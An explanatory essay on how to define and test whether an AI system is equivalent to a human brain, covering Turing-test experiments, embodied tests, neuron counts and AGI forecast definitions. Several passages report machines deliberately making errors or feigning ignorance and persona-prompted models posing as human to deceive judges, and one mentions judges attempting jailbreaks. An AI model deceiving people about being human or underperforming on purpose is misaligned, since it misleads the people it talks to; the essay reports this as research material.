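# How to specify and test whether an artificial system is equivalent to a human brain

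## What a specification of brain equivalence has to fix

People usually judge artificial intelligence against the human brain, but they do so in different ways. They may compare exam scores, how human a conversation feels, internal wiring, or energy use. A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the claim that a system "matches the human brain" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what has to match, how closely, and who measures it.

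An operational specification is a list of criteria that decides whether a system qualifies as equivalent to a human brain. Each criterion states a measurement, a threshold and a procedure. Brain equivalence then means only that a system meets the chosen criteria. Chen (2026) complains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that no definition of intelligence is widely accepted, so everyone measures it in their own way. A specification does not end that disagreement, but it shows which measurement a given claim rests on.

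### Operational definitions

An operational definition explains a term by describing how to measure what it refers to. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he could not say what pressure he had reached until he had a new way to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how he generalised this lesson in 1927, using length as his main example. A ruler can measure a table but not the distance to the moon, which astronomers infer from the travel time of light, and even that method doesn't work for distant stars. Bridgman concluded that different operations define different concepts, but he allowed two concepts to share a name if their results agree wherever both operations work.

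"Human-level" is poorly defined under this rule, because an exam score and a judge's verdict after a conversation come from different operations and may rank machines differently.

Philosophers came to reject the strong form of Bridgman's doctrine, which holds that a concept means only how it is measured. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats as time since last feeding, which he could control, but he did not deny that hunger is also a feeling. Donald Gillies objected that if a method defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can ask whether it is a good one. Later psychologists used operational definitions as provisional tools, and that seems the right way to treat a definition of brain equivalence too. The list determines which systems qualify, but people can still argue about whether it is a sensible list.

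Chen's argument uses four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. For example, defining intelligence as the time needed to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail the similarity test.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, which is the best-known example of replacing a vague question with a procedure. He rejected as absurd the idea of answering the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, which would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with two players. At first the players are a man and a woman, and the interrogator has to say which is which while the man tries to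 mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

People who disagree completely about what thinking is can run Turing's imitation game and agree on the score. The players communicate by typed messages, so the machine does not have to match a human's looks or voice. Turing saw no more reason to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

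### Performance, imitation and emulation

People who claim that an artificial system matches the brain usually mean one of three things. Human-level performance means doing tasks at least as well as a stated group of humans, by any method. Behaviour is indistinguishable if a stated kind of judge cannot reliably tell it from a human's. An emulation is a model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal mechanisms at a stated level of detail.

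A machine may have to perform worse than it can to imitate a human. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the hidden player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

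An expert system is a program confined to a narrow field, such as diagnosis from laboratory results. If one answered as fast as a calculator and made fewer errors than specialists, it would have human-level performance on that task. But any judge who timed its answers would immediately identify it as a machine, and its internal rules and tables would have no counterpart to a neuron.

By contrast, a chatbot that pauses before replying, misspells words and avoids arithmetic might fool a casual judge for five minutes, and developers have claimed such successes for several systems. The typing errors only help it fool the judge. It may be unable to do anyone's job, and its errors don't make its mechanism more like a brain's.

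An example of emulation has to be partly imaginary. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A computer model that reproduced the activity of this tissue for the same causal reasons would be an emulation of a piece of cortex, but it would do nothing useful and could not converse with a judge. Existing human-scale simulations are weaker examples. Their builders ran them as feasibility tests with simplified biophysics, and nobody has a complete human wiring diagram to put into them.

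Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "simulation" for a model that matches outputs without necessarily reproducing the mechanism. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which can copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it.

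A whole-brain emulation would meet the other two targets only in part. By definition, it matches the outputs of the original brain, so a faithful emulation with suitable senses and a voice should talk like its original. It would also do arithmetic like its original, so an excellent emulation of an ordinary person would fail a specification that sets its threshold at expert level. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) notes that people do not usually use "human-level AI" to mean AI that is indistinguishable from a human. It adds that the first machine at least as good as a human at every skill would in practice be much better at many of them. Such a machine would be easy to distinguish from a human unless it deliberately limited its performance.

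### The parts of a criterion

Whatever the target, a criterion has to specify seven things before anyone can apply it. Turing's 1950 forecast is a useful example because it specifies more of them than most later claims do. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

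| Item | What it settles | Turing's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Which hardware, software, tools, people and energy count as part of the system | A digital computer storing about 10^9 binary digits; no limit on energy |
| Reference population | Whose results set the threshold | Not specified, though the judge is an "average interrogator" |
| Tasks or stimuli | What the system has to respond to | Typed questions on almost any subject |
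| Measure | The quantity that the testers record | Share of correct identifications |
| Threshold | The value that counts as a pass | No more than 70% |
| Time allowed | Length of a session, and speed of response | Five minutes of questioning |
| Acceptable error rates | How often the test may pass a bad system or fail a good one | Not stated, and no number of sessions |

Even this reading is open to dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing did not specify a duration for the game itself, and that commentators score it by different rules. Some use the 70% figure as the pass mark. Others require the machine to convince the interrogator that it is the human more often than chance, and others compare the interrogator's accuracy with accuracy in the man-and-woman game. A machine that interrogators identify correctly in 65% of sessions would pass under the first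 rule but fail under the second, because it convinces them only 35% of the time. Whether it passes under the third depends on how well men impersonate women.

A specification has to define the boundary of the system being tested. If a computer plays the game well because a human is operating it by remote control, the result is not evidence about computers. Web search, calculators and human helpers raise less obvious versions of this problem, so the specification has to fix in advance which of them the system may use and whether the humans in the comparison may use them too.

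Measures and thresholds are also hard to choose. AI Impacts imagines a machine that replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If the specification requires haircuts as good as a human's, machines may take over the whole trade without ever counting as human-level at it. If it accepts slightly worse haircuts, it has to state how much worse they can be. When the aim is to show equivalence, this limit is called the equivalence margin, the largest difference between machine and human that the specification allows.

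Error rates are the item people most often leave out of a specification. Suppose interrogators can correctly identify a machine 80% of the time, so it should fail under Turing's 70% limit. Over ten independent sessions, it still has about a 32% chance of passing, because the interrogators may by chance give seven or fewer correct answers. Over 100 sessions, that chance falls to about 1%. A machine that interrogators correctly identify 65% of the time should pass, but it has about a 26% chance of failing over ten sessions and about a 12% chance over 100. More sessions reduce both errors, but someone has to choose how much of each to tolerate, and that choice determines how many sessions the test needs.

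### The human brain in figures

Criteria about structure or energy need figures for the brain, and the familiar ones are less certain than their frequent use suggests. The brain uses about 20 W. This rounded textbook value comes from the brain's share of a resting body's energy use, roughly a fifth of about 100 W. It varies somewhat with a person's size, and comparing it with a machine's consumption raises separate problems about what to count.

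The figure of 86 billion neurons rests on four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, went back to the 2009 study behind it, which examined four men aged 50 to 71 and found a mean of 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the population mean is wide:

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion, or 73 to 99 billion.

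Here 3.182 is the standard multiplier for a sample of four. Another group applied the same technique to five women aged 71 to 84 and got a mean of 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds that age, sex and brain weight don't clearly explain the gap, and suspects that undetected errors in the procedure may contribute.

Lent (2025) defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, although his own group produced the lower count. He also stresses how difficult it is to study post-mortem human brains. Some independent support comes from *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, which used a different counting method on four Danish brains and described the 2009 results as within the normal range once the cerebellum is excluded.

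The figure of 86 billion neurons is accurate enough for estimating a computer's size, but not for setting a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. Ninety percent of 86 billion is about 77 billion, more than any of the five women had. The percentage therefore has to refer to the particular brain under study, as it does in their definition, and someone has to count that brain's neurons.

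Synapse counts are even less certain. Popular accounts range from roughly 100 trillion (10^14), in *From glowing neurons to newborn memories* (2025), to a quadrillion (10^15), given by Aberlin in *Special Delivery*. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, and the largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre. The mouse sample has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, and at that rate 86 billion neurons would have about 4 × 10^14. This rough estimate falls within the range but doesn't narrow it much, because mouse cortex is a poor guide to the human cerebellum. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and most of those receive only a handful of inputs. Any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses therefore carries this tenfold uncertainty.

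### Necessary, sufficient and indicative criteria

A criterion is necessary if nothing can qualify without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it qualifies. It is indicative if meeting it makes the conclusion more probable but later evidence could still overturn that conclusion. Much of the disagreement over Turing's game arises because people assume different relations between the game and intelligence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sorts the objections by these relations.

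Intelligent creatures might lose the imitation game because they refuse to pretend, or because their language follows different conventions. This is a good objection only to treating success in the game as necessary for thinking. Turing had already conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be very different from a man. On the interpretation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that playing well is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, and so did not offer the game as a definition.

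The philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead is the standard counterexample to the claim that humanlike behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. Blockhead looks human and runs on an enormous look-up tree that stores a response to every input it could meet at each stage of its life. It could behave exactly as a given person would, yet Block credits it with the intelligence of a toaster. The usual reply is that no such thing could exist. Drew McDermott calculated that a table covering a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, which would not fit into the observable universe. That reply seems to work against look-up tables, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Turing test acknowledges that it does not rule out more economical ways of faking intelligence. The entry reads Turing as treating success in the test as evidence of intelligence rather than proof.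 On this reading, success in many long sessions against varied and skilled opponents should raise confidence a great deal, while success in one short session against novices should raise it slightly.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by grading models on features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. They intend this minimum only as a necessary criterion, so a model that meets it is still only a candidate. How well the model's predictions match a real brain is measured separately.

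Whoever writes a specification can stipulate that each criterion is necessary and that the whole list is sufficient for brain equivalence. This settles which systems get the label, but the label is still at best indicative of thinking, understanding or anything else outside the list. An easy way to check necessary criteria is to apply them to people. For example, a rule requiring at least 77 billion neurons would disqualify all five women in the lower count.

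### Why forecasts need a definition

A forecast for "human-level AI" depends on the criterion that the system has to meet. Turing made two forecasts, which are compatible because they apply to different tests. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. In 1952 he said that success in the unrestricted game would take at least 100 years, which means 2052 or later.

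Cost can change a forecast date just as much. AI Impacts distinguishes being human-level "at any cost" from being human-level at human cost, and a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year meets only the first standard. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 used a stricter condition, that unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. One forecaster may therefore give an early date for the expensive system and another a late date for the surveys' condition without disagreeing about what will happen.

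## Behaviour that judges cannot tell from a human's

The usual test of indistinguishable behaviour is still Turing's imitation game. Using it as a measurement requires a judge, a human witness, a machine, a channel for their messages, a time limit and a verdict. Experimenters have varied all of these, and the same machine can pass one version and fail another.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. In a three-party test, which is closer to Turing's description, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, knows that there is one of each, and has to pick the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites a two-party experiment in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the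 same judges called real people human, because a trusting judge may call nearly everyone human.

The three-party test avoids this problem because a judge who guesses will be right half the time, however trusting they are. It is also harder for the machine, which has to compete with a real person. In earlier three-party tests, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

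### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen ran two experiments with five-minute games and first released the results as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and then 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge saw two chat panels side by side and started both conversations. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages so that their speed would not give it away. At the end, the judge picked the human, rated their own confidence in the choice and gave a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

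The machines were three large language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The basic prompt instructed a language model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human. It also included the rules, some recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as what they were earning. A longer "persona" prompt also instructed the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

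They then ran a third experiment to check whether five minutes was too short. It had 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. Each game lasted exactly 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific workers, 15 min |
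|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | Not tested |

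Jones and Bergen say that a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By that rule, every model with the persona passed in every group. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed with the Prolific workers but failed with the undergraduates.

The results are different under Turing's limit of 70% correct identifications, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa meet that standard overall even with the basic prompt. ELIZA comes close with the Prolific workers, who identified it correctly 73% of the time.

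Jones and Bergen acknowledge a statistical weakness in the pass rule. A result "not significantly below 50%" may mean that the machine is as convincing as a person, or only that the experiment was too small to detect the difference. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55% if the games are treated as independent. With an equivalence margin of ten percentage points, the whole interval would have to lie between 40% and 60%, so this result would not establish equivalence. Neither would LLaMa's 56% in the longer games, with an interval of about 48% to 64%.

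Careless judges also help the machine under this rule, because random guesses push every score towards 50%. The experiments included ELIZA to detect such guessing. Judges picked it as the human in only 23% of the five-minute games, so they cannot all have been guessing. If every attentive judge had spotted ELIZA, nearly half of the verdicts on it would have been guesses. This is an upper limit, since some judges picked ELIZA for a reason, such as thinking that an AI would not be so rude. For the 15-minute games, the same limit is about a third. The longer experiment is therefore better evidence, although its scores for the language models are less dramatic.

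Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt does not undermine a pass, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right, but the system that passed then includes the persona that people wrote and selected, as well as the model. With only the basic prompt, which instructed it to seem human, GPT-4.5 lost most of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so.

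### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges who would ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but the San Diego judges mostly chatted. They made small talk about daily activities or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because the models had learned from a great deal of text on these subjects. They did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, but few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen cannot say whether these methods work or whether better judges happened to use them.

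The judges' reasons were mostly about manner too. They cited linguistic style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%, and some cited only a feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or judged a witness human for not knowing something. To pass as human, a modern language model has to feign ignorance, much as Turing's machine would have needed to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

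The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, and they could ask their fellow students about campus slang or places to eat. But they did better with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain the difference. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect on accuracy in either group. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay judges for correct answers or tell them after each game whether they had been right, so the results describe untrained judges with little at stake.

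Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Machines can now answer difficult questions, which looked like their main obstacle in 1950. According to Jones and Bergen, a judge compares each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. If that idea is outdated or mistaken, a machine can match the judge's idea of a human better than a real person does.

This explanation weakens another of Jones and Bergen's arguments, that superficial tricks alone cannot win a three-party test because the machine has to seem more human than half of its human opponents. If judges rely heavily on style, and a slangy teenager fits their idea of a human better than an ordinary Prolific worker does, a stylistic trick could win a majority of games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if given the same instructions. An experiment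 that gave them the persona prompt would help to settle the matter.

### Why a score above 50% is a detectable difference

A machine that judges cannot distinguish from a person should win about half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so the judges were responding to a real difference between it and the human witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who knew this could reverse each judge's choice and correctly identify the machine in 73% of games, slightly above the limit that Turing set for his judges.

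The threshold should therefore depend on the purpose of the test. If the concern is fraud, a higher score is worse because it means the machine deceives people more often. A specification of equivalence needs both a lower limit below 50% and an upper limit above it. By that standard, GPT-4.5 with its persona fails in both groups. GPT-5 is a borderline case, since its 59% in the longer games is only marginally above chance.

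Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform humans in this kind of test, and that a score above 50% shows that the experimenters ran it incorrectly. They were criticising GPT-4's 54% in the earlier two-party test, where the objection is weak because no human was competing for the verdict and 50% was not the human score. The objection applies better to the 73% from the three-party test. Even there, a score above 50% can come from a sound experiment and show that people have mistaken ideas about humans.

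Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly beat the other because of personality or manner. This is a reasonable point, and testers could check it by running games with two human witnesses, which the San Diego experiments did not include. The average win rate in such games has to be 50%, but the spread between individuals would show whether GPT-4.5's 73% is within the normal human range. If one person in ten wins that often, GPT-4.5 resembles an unusually convincing human, but if hardly anyone does, it is behaving in a way that people do not.

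### Stricter conditions

Rahimov and colleagues want to keep the test but make it harder. They object that the San Diego participants switched between judging and acting as witnesses, read the instructions for both roles together, and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. They also point out that the judges became less accurate over successive rounds, when practice should have helped. A judge who has caught one machine may expect the next to behave the same way, although it could be a different model.

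They tested two sets of conditions on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. In the simple version, participants chatted in a single window for two minutes. In the enhanced version, they had two windows and five minutes, passed a short quiz on the instructions, and received a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict. The human witness received the same bonus, which was a reason to help the judge. All the chats used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. Without a persona prompt, judges identified it correctly 68% of the time in the simple version and 93% in the enhanced one. With a prompt that told the model to pose as a human, accuracy was 44% in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced one.

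These results are suggestive, but the comparison has serious problems. The groups had only 29 to 41 judges each. The enhanced version changed the windows, the time, the quiz and the pay together, so nobody can say which change helped. The simple version had no human partners, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. A small model's failure is also weak evidence about large models. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which has about 400 times as many parameters, did about as well as the human participants in the San Diego games.

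Both language models also passed in the 15-minute experiment, which answers the criticism about conversation length but not those about pay or training. Rahimov and colleagues also cite an experiment without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. They attribute this to the longer conversations, but GPT-4 Turbo is older than the models in the 15-minute experiment, which could also explain the result.

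### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The most detailed written protocol for an imitation game comes from a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Kapor and Kurzweil each have a representative on a committee, and the two representatives choose a third member. The committee then chooses three human judges and three human witnesses, called "foils", who must be strangers to the judges.

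Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. By comparison, each San Diego judge had at most 15 minutes for two witnesses at once. The foils and the computer may invent life stories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank for humanness, on a scale from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), is at least as high as the median rank of two of the three foils.

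Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, for a median of 3. It meets the second condition if at least two foils have medians of 3 or lower. This condition is useful because the rules don't require a judge to name exactly one machine. A generous judge could call all four candidates human, as in a two-party test, but would still have to rank them.

The rules also define the contestants. A "Human" is a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, with no genetic enhancement and no help from machine intelligence inside or outside the body. A "Computer" is any nonbiological intelligence, which may emulate biological neurons but not contain them. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet with a whole-brain emulation running on ordinary chips, but not with a device that used living neurons.

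The ban on assistance looks more important now than it did in 2002, because a human foil could pass the judge's questions to a chatbot, and the test would then compare two machines. Rahimov and colleagues propose that future tests let both sides use the internet and other AI systems. That would suit a test of how well a machine can replace a modern worker, but the wager's rule is better for comparing a machine with a human brain.

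Even this protocol has gaps. A session must contain at least three trials, but the rules do not set how many the computer has to pass. A perfect imitator could also fail a trial by chance: if every judge picked one candidate at random as the machine, two or more would pick the computer in about 16% of trials. The committee has to settle such details, along with the equipment and the measures against cheating.

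The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to *Bet 1*, the wager's public entry (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). As of April 2026, the entry showed no winner. The San Diego results do not settle the bet, since those games were far shorter and the wager's committee did not run them. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

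Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that uses the wager's rules. In October 2025 its forecast stood at 85%. A separate Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, had a median date of May 2029 at that time, which implies a probability not far above 50% by the end of 2029. The two questions have different rules and different forecasters, and either difference could explain the gap.

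### From text to the whole body

All these tests use text, which hides most of what a person can do. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) points out that typed messages leave out the machine's appearance and most of the human senses. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a series of stricter tests, which *Towards a theory of consciousness* summarises. The middle column of the table below gives his requirements, and the last column gives the evidence a tester would need.

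| Level | What must be indistinguishable | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | Everything a person can do in words | Conversation by text |
| T3, the Total Turing Test | Everything a person can do in words and with the body | A robot acting in the physical world |
| T4 | Internal functioning as well, down to neurons and molecules | Measurements inside the machine and inside brains |
| T5 | Every respect that anyone can detect empirically | Every available measurement |

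T2 and T3 are criteria for behaviour, and T4 adds the mechanism. An emulation aims at something like T4, but only at a stated level of detail. If it runs on chips, it may represent the molecules at a synapse without containing any, and a specification would need a rule for whether that counts. T5 is so much stricter that a machine using more than the brain's 20 W would fail it, because its power consumption would distinguish it from a brain.

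Harnad's T2 is also far more demanding than the San Diego test, although both use text. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he says people usually underestimate what Turing's idea requires. The candidate must have all the verbal capacities of a real human, and normal humans must be unable to tell its performance from a normal human's over a lifetime. He dismisses the idea that 20 minutes with ten judges could be enough.

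A finite experiment can show that a machine fails this standard, if even one judge can reliably identify it, but cannot show that the machine meets it. The San Diego experiments averaged results over hundreds of judges, so a few people who could identify the machine every time would hardly have changed the result. Testing against Harnad's definition would mean looking for such judges and giving them more games, perhaps starting with those who tried jailbreaks.

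The word "everything" in T3 needs care, because a person who is blind or paralysed cannot do everything that a typical body can do, but still has a human brain. A specification that required full sensory and physical ability would disqualify many people. It could instead compare the machine with people who have the same senses and range of movement. *Towards a theory of consciousness* objects that T3 and T4 are centred on humans. Monkeys that have learned some hand signs could pass some items of such tests, but the results would not show whether lower primates are conscious. This is a problem for a general test of minds, but not for a specification of equivalence to a human brain, which is meant to be centred on humans.

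Nobody has run anything close to a full T3 test. Researchers have instead tested single channels of nonverbal behaviour. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes a handshake test, in which people hold a remotely operated robotic device and report which of its movements felt more natural. It also describes the perceptual crossing experiment, in which participants slide a cursor along a line and feel a touch whenever it meets something. They have to work out whether they have met another person or a moving object only from how it responds to them.

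*React to This (RTT)* (2025), the most recent attempt, proposes a nonverbal Turing test for AI systems with bodies. Earlier work includes an eye-tracking study of whether a virtual character's gaze makes it seem human, and a version of the Turing test that uses gestures. These tests are useful because a machine might talk perfectly and still look away at the wrong moment. But passing several of them would not show that a machine passes T3, because a person coordinates gaze, gesture, movement and speech, and separate tests don't examine that coordination.

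Rahimov and colleagues propose a different extension of the test, an "Ultimate Turing Test" that adds images, tone of voice, creative work and programming. Much of that list concerns what a machine can produce, so it measures human-level performance as much as indistinguishable behaviour.

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador and colleagues, 2023) proposes an embodied Turing test, which challenges artificial models of animals to interact with the physical world as skilfully as their living counterparts. The test is meant to shift attention from language and games, which are especially well developed in humans or unique to them, to abilities that all animals share after more than 500 million years of evolution. This is useful for specifying brain equivalence because the result does not depend on how people expect a machine to talk, and using slang does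 not help a machine pass.

The name "Turing test" is slightly misleading here, since the stated standard is skill. Applying that standard to a model of a cat, for example, would require choosing tasks, measuring a group of real cats on them and deciding how close the model has to come. A robot that caught mice as often as a cat, but with movements that no cat makes, would meet the standard, even though an observer watching a recording would know at once which was the robot.

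## Performance at human level across many tasks

Human-level performance, unlike imitation, allows a machine to do its tasks in an obviously inhuman way. People often call a machine that performs at human level across a wide enough range of tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they rarely say how wide the range must be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises such definitions because they fix no set of tests, no rule for combining the results and no human comparison group. Anyone who wants to announce success can therefore choose a weak group. The same paper gives the best defence of these definitions, which is practical. If a system produces expert-quality work across a wide span of paid jobs, asking for further proof of "generality" looks like refusing to accept an obvious fact. This defence has some force, but it still needs a list of jobs and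 a standard for expert quality.

### Definitions used in forecasts

Forecasting questions need definitions that let someone decide later who was right, so they contain some of the most explicit criteria available. AI Impacts asks researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its name for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Metaculus has two questions. The easier one began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the site now calls the same target "weakly general AI". The harder one is about "general AI", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria for a prediction market. The last column of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey conducted in April and May 2026. Superforecasters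 are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Clause | HLMI (AI Impacts) | Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | General AI (Metaculus) | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task | Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type; Winograd puzzles; SAT maths; the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; building a model car; questions in many subjects; programming problems | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
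| Level | Better than human workers | 90% on Winograd; 75th percentile of students on the SAT; all 24 rooms of the game | Satisfactory car; at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average; 90% of programming problems at the first attempt | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Physical work | Included | None | The model car | Excluded |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | No limit | No limit | At most five times that of human labour |
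| Learning | Not mentioned | Under 100 hours of play; fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone uses it | Publicly described | Publicly described | On sale |
| Median date | 2042 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Winograd puzzles ask what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, and the SAT is an American university entrance exam. Both Metaculus definitions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its own exam answers, so a developer can't pass by bundling four specialised programs together. The system also has to meet every clause, so the date when a definition is met depends on when a system can meet the hardest clause.

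The medians run from 2027 to 2050, partly because the questions were worded differently and partly because different people answered them. The best evidence about wording comes from AI Impacts' latest survey, which ran in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey's 1,580 usable responses gave a median of 2042 for HLMI, but 2098 when the question was about machines being able to automate every occupation.

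These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, but differences in definitions and question format may explain part of it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with 2,778 researchers, also found a large gap, with medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations.

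The median Metaculus forecast is about three years later for the general AI criteria than for the weak ones. In its 2026 list of questions, Metaculus gives a range of September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. In late October 2025, the median was 17 October 2027 for the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and June 2033 for the general one. Within a year, the general forecast moved about two and a half years earlier, while the weak one hardly changed.

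Forecasts can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly newcomers to the field who answered a question with the HLMI wording. Half of them expected it by 2030, twelve years before the median in AI Impacts' survey. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, though they answered before ChatGPT came out. Survey medians also depend on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts first fit a curve to the few dates or probabilities each person gives and then pool the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

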